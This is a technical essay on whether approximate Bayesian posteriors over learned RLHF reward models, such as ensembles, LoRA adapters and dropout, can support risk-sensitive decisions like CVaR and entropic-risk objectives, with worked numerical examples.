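# Can approximate posteriors over learned reward models support risk-sensitive decisions?

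## Reward models, posteriors and measures of risk

A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer or a behaviour by how much people would prefer it. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the network scores highly. Robotics researchers similarly fit reward functions to comparisons between recorded behaviours. In both fields, the learned reward is a proxy for what people want, and it can be wrong, especially on answers or situations that the comparisons did not cover.

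A Bayesian treatment replaces the single reward function with a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain the comparisons. An agent can use the posterior to maximise average reward, but it can also be risk-sensitive, meaning that it avoids actions that score badly under some of the plausible functions even when their average is high. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for neural networks, so the agent has to use a tractable approximation, such as a handful of separately trained networks. It is an open question whether a risk-sensitive agent that uses an approximate posterior is still protected against a wrong reward function.

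### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that an annotator chose, and the answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Most work models the choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its original form, in which every item i has a positive strength pᵢ and beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through, gives

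P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three points to 0.95. Training adjusts the network weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the network puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer three points behind, the loss is 3.05, and the update pushes the two scores towards the right order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the last hidden state into a single number.

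The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a raw score of 4 means nothing by itself. This makes it harder to estimate uncertainty by comparing several reward models, because two networks can predict the same probabilities for every comparison while their raw scores differ by a constant, which looks like disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, trains its ensembles with an extra term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This term pulls the average of each pair towards zero, which removes most of the freedom to shift scores by a constant.

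### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model and needs no further training. It draws n answers from a reference language model and returns the one with the highest reward score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied how far this moves the output from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Earlier papers had taken the divergence to equal log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. In their toy case, where the reference model produces two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

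Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Writing π for the policy, meaning the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and π_ref for the reference model, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over answers y drawn from π and λ sets the price of drifting away. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this objective as a balance between expected reward and distance from the initial policy. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) recounts, developers fold the penalty into the reward and run PPO, a widely used policy-optimisation algorithm.

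The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ). Errors in the reward are therefore exponentiated. If the reward model overrates one answer by half a point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of 1.6 when λ = 1, and by a factor of 148 when λ = 0.1. Best-of-n has a milder form of this weakness, since selecting for high scores favours overrated answers as well as good ones. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

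### From one reward function to a posterior

Given a dataset D of comparisons, Bayes' rule for reward functions reads

p(r | D) = p(D | r) · p(r) / p(D).

The prior p(r) is the plausibility of each reward function before any labels are observed. The likelihood p(D | r) is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities that r assigns to the recorded choices. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, built their method for Atari games on this likelihood, with an extra parameter for how much to trust the labels.

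As a toy example of the rule, suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, equally plausible at first. One scores answer A a point above answer B, and the other scores it a point below. After one comparison that favours A, the first function has probability 0.73, and after three such comparisons in a row it has probability 0.95. A real reward model may have billions of weights, and p(D) is then an integral over all of them. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an analytic solution is generally unavailable, so practitioners approximate the posterior. According to *RewardUQ*, the most common approximation in RLHF is an ensemble of several networks, or of several small output heads on one pretrained language model. The average of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

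That standard deviation is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that detects a novel object in the road. Its training demonstrations don't establish how bad a collision with that object would be, but demonstrations with such objects would.

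Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in outcomes or labels, and more data does not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one, ten thousand more labels would make the estimate of that percentage very precise, but the next label would still have a 40 per cent chance of favouring the blunt reply. The Bradley–Terry formula represents this randomness by converting a score gap of 0.4 into a preference probability of about 0.6. A posterior concentrated entirely on that gap would therefore still predict disagreement, even though it contains no epistemic uncertainty.

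A reward model can express uncertainty that comes from ambiguous human preferences without expressing uncertainty about the model itself, and vice versa. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) describes networks that output a Gaussian instead of a single score, with a variance that tracks ambiguity in the human data. It contrasts them with Bayesian reward models, which put a distribution over the weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) combines the two in one Bradley–Terry model, using a random latent representation for ambiguity in the preferences and a distribution over the last layer's weights for uncertainty about the model itself. The difference matters in practice because an agent that penalises only the Gaussian's variance will avoid familiar questions on which people disagree, but the penalty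 won't necessarily steer it away from kinds of answers that nobody has labelled.

### Four measures of risk

A risk measure reduces a distribution of rewards to one number, which the agent then maximises. For example, if five equally probable reward functions give an answer scores of −5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, its mean score is 1.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is a low quantile: the smallest value x for which the probability of a reward at or below x reaches α. At α = 0.4 that is the second-lowest score, 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases, which here means the average of −5 and 1, or −2. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, define CVaR as the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, and this covers cuts that fall inside a value. At α = 0.3, for instance, the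 tail contains all of the −5 and half of the 1, so CVaR is −3. An equivalent formula, which Brown and colleagues use to optimise policies over sampled reward functions, is

CVaR_α(X) = max over s of { s − (1/α) · E[max(0, s − X)] }.

With α = 0.4 and s = 1, the expectation is 1.2, and the formula again gives 1 − 3 = −2. The formula is useful computationally because it turns the search for a cautious policy into a linear program. Conventions differ between papers. Brown and colleagues index the measure by the fraction outside the tail, so their level 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05. Finance papers often average the largest losses, while work on rewards averages the lowest rewards.

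Entropic risk weights low rewards exponentially. For β > 0 it equals −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βX)]. Marthe and colleagues write the same quantity with a negative β. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives its limits as the mean when β shrinks to zero and the worst case when β grows. For small β the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, an expansion that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) cite in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. For the five scores at β = 0.1, the expansion gives 0.50 and the exact value is 0.44. At β = 1 the exact value is −3.39, and the score of −5 accounts for 99.6 per cent of the sum inside the logarithm.

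The last measure subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the mean. *RewardUQ* uses it as the lower end of a confidence interval. With k = 1 and the usual divisor K − 1 for a sample of K scores, the result is 1 − 3.54 = −2.54.

| Measure | Calculation on −5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 / 5 | 1 |
| VaR at α = 0.4 | second-lowest score | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.4 | (−5 + 1) / 2 | −2 |
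| Entropic risk, β = 1 | −log[(e⁵ + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) / 5] | −3.39 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1 − 3.54 | −2.54 |

The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a second answer scores 0.5 under all five functions, and therefore 0.5 on every measure. The first answer is better than the second on the mean and VaR but worse on the other three measures.

VaR and the mean-minus-spread rule each have a defect. VaR does not depend on how low the scores below the quantile are, so if the lowest score fell from −5 to −50, VaR at α = 0.4 would still be 1. The mean-minus-spread rule can fall when a score improves. If only the top score rises, from 4 to 24, the mean rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 11.07, so the result drops from −2.54 to −6.07, although the answer now does at least as well under every reward function. This cannot happen with CVaR or entropic risk because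 they are monotone, meaning that a reward at least as high in every case cannot lower the measure. An objective determined mainly by the worst cases is called a tail objective. CVaR and entropic risk both react strongly to the lowest values, as does the minimum over an ensemble, which for five equally weighted scores equals CVaR at α = 0.2.

### Two tails that share the name CVaR

In the example above the five scores came from five reward functions. They could equally have come from five answers that a policy gives to one prompt, all scored by a single reward function. Papers call both quantities CVaR, and they protect against different things. For a fixed reward function r, the tail over outputs is

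CVaR_α of r(x, y), with y drawn from π.

The tail over reward functions first averages the outputs and then looks at the worst functions:

CVaR_α of E_y[r(x, y)], with r drawn from p(r | D).

Suppose two equally probable reward functions score two answers as follows.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward function 2 | 0 | 4 |

A policy that gives each answer half the time has a tail over outputs of 0, because the worst half of its answers scores 0 under either reward function. Its tail over reward functions is 2, since its expected reward is 2 under both. A policy that always gives answer A has no variation in its outputs, so its tail over outputs is 4 under the first function and 0 under the second, or 2 on average. Its tail over reward functions at α = 0.5 is 0. The two objectives therefore rank the policies in opposite orders.

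Eriksson and Dimitrakakis draw the same distinction for an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. Applying a risk-averse utility to each outcome before averaging controls aleatoric risk, while applying it to the expected return within each candidate environment controls epistemic risk. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) also takes the expectation over outcomes first and then applies the risk measure, although there the transition probabilities are uncertain and the rewards are known. Only the tail over reward functions directly helps with errors in a learned reward, because training a policy on the worst outputs under one reward function still assumes that function is correct.

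The tail over reward functions can be computed for the policy as a whole or separately for each answer. Best-of-n has to score answers one at a time, so a cautious version computes the tail for each answer. In the table, A and B then both receive 0 at α = 0.5, so the mixed policy averages 0, whereas computing the tail for the whole policy gave 2. Scoring each answer separately is always at least as pessimistic, because the worst reward function can differ between answers.

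### The argument in five premises

The argument for caution is that an agent can avoid answers that might be bad by maximising a tail measure over the posterior. The posterior describes which reward functions remain plausible, and the tail measure is low for any answer to which some of them give a low reward. Applying this argument to neural networks requires five premises. Together they support the conclusion, but a good result does not require all of them. A crude ensemble may improve behaviour simply because it happens to rank harmful answers low, so an improvement is weak evidence that the ensemble resembles the posterior.

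1. The posterior covers the ways the reward could be wrong. Bayes' rule only moves probability among functions that the prior allows, by way of a likelihood that the modeller chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many do, the functions that fit the labels best score confident errors highly, and further labels of the same kind concentrate the posterior on the mistake. Missing data are less dangerous than misleading data. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes datasets in which every rejected answer is obviously bad, so that the comparisons teach format or refusal and little about subtle truthfulness. With a reasonable prior, an exact posterior would stay wide on truthfulness there, and a cautious agent could make use of that width.

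2. The approximation is close to the posterior. A few output heads on one language model can differ only in how they use the representation they share. If that representation is fixed and has lost a distinction that matters to people, no head can recover it, whereas a posterior over all the weights would include networks that keep it.

3. The spread of the approximation grows on unfamiliar inputs, those out of distribution for the reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss counts only the training pairs and places no demand on behaviour elsewhere, so separately trained networks may extrapolate in the same direction and agree for no good reason. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), which works mainly on navigation, argues that a language model's sequence likelihood and token entropy are not safety signals by default, and that developers should test a candidate verifier against actual labels of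 harm or failure before using it as a reward.

4. This survives optimisation. An ensemble's spread may be informative on ordinary answers and lose its value once a policy searches for answers with a high mean and a low spread, because that search also turns up answers that all the members overrate together. Zhang and colleagues caution that even estimation errors with no adversary behind them can grow when a control mechanism acts on the estimate.

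5. A tail measure of the approximation is close to the same measure of the posterior. Two distributions can share a mean and a standard deviation and still differ badly in their worst 5 per cent. In the bound that Prashanth and Bhat (2019) prove in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, the permitted gap in CVaR is the distance between the two distributions divided by α, a factor of 20 at α = 0.05.

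## What a posterior over reward functions can and cannot express

Even an exact posterior would protect a cautious agent only if it gave some probability to reward functions close to what people want, and if its spread reflected the uncertainty that matters for the agent's choices. Both conditions are hard to meet when the posterior is inferred from comparisons between answers.

### A free constant for every prompt

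The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons leave a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt x. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the median and the minimum over an ensemble meaningless, because each network may learn a different constant. For example, if network 1 scores answer A two points above answer B, and network 2 scores B one point above A, then which answer has the higher minimum depends on the two networks' constants.

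| Constant added | Scores of A | Scores of B | Minimum of A and of B | Variance of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0.5 |
| 10 to network 1 | 12, 0 | 10, 1 | 0 and 1 | 72 and 40.5 |
| 10 to network 2 | 2, 10 | 0, 11 | 2 and 0 | 32 and 60.5 |

All three rows fit the comparisons equally well. Once the constants are far apart, the minimum ranks the answers as the network with the lower constant does, and in an ensemble of three, the median ranks them as the network with the middle constant does. The constants also determine which answer has the higher variance and so looks more uncertain. The mean can still be used to compare answers within a prompt because the constants shift the averages of A and B equally.

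Even an exact posterior can contain uncertainty that is irrelevant to a decision. Suppose the rewards of A and B have independent normal priors with standard deviation 1. Comparisons between A and B give information about the difference between the rewards but not their sum, which keeps its prior distribution. After unlimited comparisons, the difference is known exactly, but each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.71. Penalizing that standard deviation would lower both scores because of uncertainty that cannot affect the choice between A and B.

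Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants with the same extra loss term as *RewardUQ*, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where η is small and positive. For a pair with scores 12 and 10 the term equals 484η, and subtracting 11 from both scores brings it to zero without changing their difference. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The term acts only on training pairs, so the networks' constants may differ again on a new prompt. One could then subtract from each network's scores its average score on a few reference answers to that prompt.

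Centring suits choices among answers to one prompt, but it can do harm when a developer selects answers across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of a pool of answers to 378 prompts. Subtracting each prompt's reference average left every ranking within a prompt intact but lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models in their main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Three of those models were trained only on pairwise preferences. Their per-prompt constants evidently carried some information about which prompts had good answers, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not require this.

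*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much unlimited comparisons can determine about the reward in sequential tasks. If labellers compare fragments of behaviour of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only whole episodes, the comparisons cannot detect adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the state with the same value at every starting state. These additions sum to the same constant over every episode, so the best policy stays the same. An agent that penalised uncertainty about the reward of single steps could therefore be reacting to differences that don't affect any decision.

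Skalse and colleagues also show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. If annotators always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal the order of the rewards but not their scale. The Bradley–Terry model infers the scale from the error rate. If annotators choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the inferred gap in reward is one point. If more careful annotators chose it 95 per cent of the time, the inferred gap for the same pair would be three points. CVaR and entropic risk depend on the size of these gaps, so they also depend on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

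### Uncertainty about differences

The spread of the difference between two rewards depends on how they vary together. If they have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation ρ across the posterior, then

Var(r_A − r_B) = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ · s_A · s_B.

Suppose the posterior is Gaussian, both rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and A's mean is 1.5 points higher. If the rewards are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.83, and the probability that A is better is 0.70. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.89 and the probability rises to 0.95. High correlations are plausible for answers to the same prompt, which often share most of their content, and a free constant raises them further.

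Checks on single predictions cannot detect such dependence. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one forecaster believes a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on each independent toss. Another believes the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give each toss a 2/3 probability of heads, but the first puts the probability of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049 and the second puts it at 1 in 3.

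The usual penalties for uncertain rewards use only each answer's own distribution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, where λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. If λ = 1 and both scores have a standard deviation of 2, this lowers each score by 2. A keeps its lead of 1.5 whatever the correlation between the scores, so the penalty adds no caution about the choice between A and B.

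When the spreads are unequal, such a penalty can reverse a fairly safe choice. Suppose A has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.5, and B has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The penalised scores are −2.125 and −2, so the agent picks B, although at a correlation of 0.9 A is better with probability 0.81. Comparisons establish how far one reward lies below another but not how low either is, so they cannot justify choosing B on the ground that it tends to lose less when both rewards are very low.

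*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) limits a more suitable quantity, the variance of the change in expected reward when a new policy replaces the reference policy, but it assumes that errors are independent across answers. If the reward errors for A and B each have a standard deviation of 2, its formula gives a variance of 8 for a switch from always giving B to always giving A. The correct variance is 0.8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9 and 15.2 if the correlation is −0.9, so the limit can be far too strict or too loose.

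*RewardUQ* bounds the probability that one answer is preferred to another by pairing the highest plausible reward of one with the lowest plausible reward of the other. Suppose two answers' mean rewards differ by 1.5 and each reward has a standard deviation of 2. Bounds of one standard deviation then run from 0.08 to 0.996. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, using the standard deviation of their difference narrows the range to 0.65 to 0.92.

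Other methods measure uncertainty relative to a reference. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a reference vector in feature space. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvPO, which scores all the policy's answers with a single reward function, the worst in a confidence region around the fitted last-layer weights. It subtracts the reward of reference answers, so features common to both cancel. The paper proves that this is less conservative than penalising each answer separately.

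On a summarisation task, AdvPO won 67 per cent of comparisons and lost 30 per cent against a version that used the same uncertainty estimate but applied separate penalties. The reference answers may account for much of this advantage, since AdvPO also won 74 per cent of comparisons and lost 17 per cent against a version of itself without them.

One weakness of AdvPO's confidence region is that it is built from the features of individual answers. If both answers in every pair were equally formal, the region would imply little uncertainty about the value of formality, even though the comparisons contained no information about it. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by using the differences between paired answers' features, but it then gives the uncertainty of each answer separately.

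### More data around a wrong answer

So far the annotators have behaved as the model assumes. Suppose instead that A is one point better than B, but B is longer and all the annotators overrate it by two points because of its length. They will choose A only 27 per cent of the time, and the posterior for the gap will centre on −1. Its standard deviation is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.023 after 10,000, so the true gap of +1 lies about 9 and then 89 standard deviations from the centre. A cautious agent will choose B, and will become more confident in that choice as it gets more data.

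*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) studies models whose log-likelihood is concave, a class that includes Bradley–Terry rewards linear in fixed features. If the prior allows the true parameter, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. If the prior excludes it, the best available target is the allowed parameter whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) concludes from a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that, under a wrong model, a nominal 95 per cent region may contain its target with a frequency arbitrarily far from 95 per cent.

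Comparing a model's predictions with the data can reveal some errors that the posterior does not. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fit tends towards three equal scores and the posterior narrows around a tie. A developer who compared the predicted 50 per cent with the observed 67 per cent would notice the misfit. The same comparison would not reveal the shared taste for length, because the biased reward function predicts the biased labels perfectly.

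Differing aims among annotators can also go unnoticed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and may mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of the labels favour leaving it out. Bradley–Terry training therefore assigns a reward 1.39 points higher to leaving it out.

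A single group of undecided annotators could have produced the same 80–20 split, and the pooled data do not distinguish the two cases. The model treats the disagreement as aleatoric label noise, and the epistemic spread shrinks as labels accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to the alternatives. This ranking reflects how many people object but not how much is at stake for each. They propose giving each answer a distribution of scores, so that an agent can act on a low quantile.

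### Where the prior decides

Where the comparisons give no information about the reward function, the likelihood is flat and the posterior equals the prior. In the linear head of *RewardUQ*, for example, a direction in feature space keeps its prior variance if the paired answers never differ along it. Making the prior ten times narrower would make the uncertainty along that direction ten times smaller, and more of the same data would not correct a poor choice of prior.

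Tail objectives are sensitive to the prior when the data don't cover an action. Suppose an agent considers an action of a kind that nobody has judged. The reward functions still consistent with the data score it either 1 or −100, and doing nothing scores 0. If the prior gives −100 a probability of 1 per cent, the action's CVaR at α = 0.05 is −19.2 and the agent refuses. At 0.01 per cent, the CVaR is 0.80 and the agent goes ahead. The decision changes at a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and only the modeller's choice of prior determines whether the probability is above or below that.

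Hardly anyone deliberately chooses a neural network's prior over reward functions. The architecture, the distribution of initial weights and the pretrained representation together imply one, including which familiar cases an unfamiliar case is assumed to resemble. Skalse and colleagues argue that if a learned reward is moved to a new environment where the agent can reach very different states, the reward there depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm, and they see no way to obtain guarantees.

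### Would a wider hypothesis class help?

If the hypothesis class contains the truth and the prior gives it some weight, the posterior will not rule it out. A defender of the first premise can therefore blame these failures on models that are too narrow. But a more flexible reward network would only fit the annotators' preference for length more closely. The class needs to include a model of the annotators in which the labels reflect the true gap plus an unknown bias.

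Adding that bias restores some caution. In the example with A and B, unlimited labels establish that the true gap and the bias sum to −1. If the two have independent normal priors with standard deviation 1, the posterior for the true gap has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The correct value of +1 is then about two standard deviations from the mean instead of 89.

The drawback is that this uncertainty never shrinks, because the comparisons cannot separate the gap from the bias. Its size also depends on the prior. A narrow prior on the bias brings back much of the original overconfidence. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the posterior has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.45, which puts the correct value four standard deviations away. With a wide prior, the agent may refuse many good answers indefinitely.

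Widening the class does not make the missing information recoverable either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when something hidden affects the choices, no deterministic learning algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited pooled comparisons. Other kinds of evidence can help. Skalse and colleagues show that combining data sources reduces ambiguity when each source settles something the other leaves open. In the grant example, a record of each annotator's income would reveal the disagreement, and ratings of how much the information matters to each user would show that the minority has far more at stake.

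## How ensembles, dropout, Laplace and MCMC approximate a posterior

Despite its limits, the exact posterior is the standard for judging the approximations developers use for neural networks. Each approximation produces a spread of scores for an answer. Ensembles get this spread from the different starting weights of several networks, dropout from random masks inside one network, Laplace from the curvature of the loss, and MCMC from a random walk through the weights. These spreads match posterior uncertainty only under certain assumptions, which are easiest to see in a model small enough to solve exactly.

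### An example with a known answer

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, quality and length, so that r = w_q · quality + w_l · length. The two weights have independent standard normal priors. The data are 1,000 comparisons in which one answer exceeds the other by one unit in both quality and length, and annotators chose that answer 750 times.

The Bradley–Terry probability for such a pair is σ(w_q + w_l), so the comparisons constrain only the sum of the weights. A rate of 75 per cent corresponds to a sum of log 3, or 1.10, and 1,000 comparisons reduce the sum's standard deviation to 0.07. The difference w_l − w_q keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation √2.

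Now consider a poor, very long answer with features (−1, 3). Its reward is

−w_q + 3w_l = (w_q + w_l) + 2(w_l − w_q),

which has mean 1.10 and standard deviation 2√2, or 2.83. An answer with features (1, 1) has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.07. The comparisons show that people like something about the larger answers, but they don't show whether it is the quality or the length, and the long answer is good only if it is the length.

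### Ensembles of separate networks

A deep ensemble starts K networks from different random weights, trains each of them on the comparisons, and scores a new answer with all of them. The reward and its uncertainty are then

r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k and u = √[Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)].

Training and scoring with K networks take K times as much compute as with one, and storing them takes K times as much memory. Using u to estimate the posterior standard deviation requires the trained networks to be distributed like draws from the posterior, and there is no reason to expect this from ordinary training.

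In the example, suppose each member starts with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Every training pair differs by (1, 1), so every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1.10 but leaves their difference unchanged. The members' scores for the long answer therefore have a standard deviation of 2√2 · 0.1, or 0.28. This is a tenth of the exact value, because the starting weights vary a tenth as much as they do under the prior. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, would remove even that spread, because it gives this small model a single best solution to which all the members would converge.

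Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called anchoring. For each member k, they draw an anchor a_k from the prior and then pull the weights towards that anchor instead of towards zero. For a reward model, member k minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + ‖w − a_k‖² / (2nτ²),

where n is the number of comparisons and τ is the standard deviation of the prior. The data have no bearing on the difference between the two weights in the example, so each member keeps the difference in its anchor. The anchors vary as much as the prior, and the spread for the long answer is the correct 2.83.

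Anchoring is less accurate where there are data. The members all fit the same labels, so the standard deviation of their sums is only 0.004 instead of 0.07. Pearce and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the prior and likelihood are Gaussian. The ensemble has the right mean but usually too little variance, except in directions the data don't constrain, where the variance is exact. Making the variance exact everywhere would require wider anchors, and the right width depends on how precisely the data determine each direction, which a modeller rarely knows in advance.

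Adding noise to the labels solves this problem in simple cases. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for linear models with Gaussian noise, fitting each ensemble member to freshly perturbed labels while pulling it towards its own draw from the prior produces exact posterior samples. When the data are comparisons, one can instead resample the pairs with replacement for each member, which brings the spread of the sum in the example back to about 0.07. Osband and colleagues preferred a variant that adds a fixed random function to each trainable network and fits the sum to the data, so that the starting weights no longer have to serve as the prior as well.

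*RewardUQ* uses a related penalty, (κ/d) · ‖w − w_init‖², which pulls each of its d-weight heads towards its own random starting point to keep the heads diverse. For this penalty to match the anchored loss, and so have a Bayesian reading, the starting weights would have to vary as much as the prior, and κ would have to equal d/(2nτ²), so that the pull weakens as data accumulate. In the example, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a spread of 0.28 for the long answer however strong the pull is. A developer who adds the penalty but keeps a small default initialisation is therefore using a narrow prior, probably without meaning to.

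### Shared backbones and LoRA

Several copies of a large language model take a lot of compute and memory, so many ensembles share most of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one encoder and took the lowest of the three scores. Each head adds only one weight per hidden unit, and the shared model needed one pass through the training data, whereas they trained each full copy for three passes.

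This saving requires assuming that the shared features contain every distinction that matters. If the encoder in the example outputs only the sum of quality and length, it loses no information on the training pairs, where the two always move together. But the long answer then has a sum of 2, the same as an answer with features (1, 1), so every head gives the two answers the same reward. Even an exact posterior over the head would give the long answer a reward of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

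Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the network at moderate cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. An input h then produces the output

W₀h + BAh,

where A has r rows and B has r columns, for a small rank r. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and with r = 8 its correction has 65,536. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes if they share the frozen weights, against 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

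A LoRA ensemble trains K such corrections, called adapters, usually with a separate reward head for each. The adapters can recover distinctions that the pretrained model's last layer had lost. Scoring still takes K passes through the network, because the members' internal features differ. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of Bayesian methods for adapters, that such an ensemble samples from the true posterior in principle. But the quality-and-length example shows that different random seeds are not enough, because the seeds must also reproduce the prior.

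LoRA's usual initialisation makes that harder. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and every member begins with the pretrained model's internal features. The loss in *RewardUQ* pulls each adapter towards its starting weights, and therefore pulls every member towards those same features. The members' rewards initially differ only because their heads are random. Anchors in the sense of Pearce and colleagues would need random values for B as well, so that the members start from different plausible functions.

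### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at every step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave it a Bayesian interpretation. They consider random weight matrices of the form

W = M · diag(z), with each entry of z equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

They show that training M with dropout amounts to minimising the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of layered functions. To estimate uncertainty, one leaves the random masks on after training, scores the answer T times, and takes the mean and variance of the scores. Their full variance formula also adds a constant for observation noise, which is aleatoric and should not be included in a penalty for uncertain rewards.

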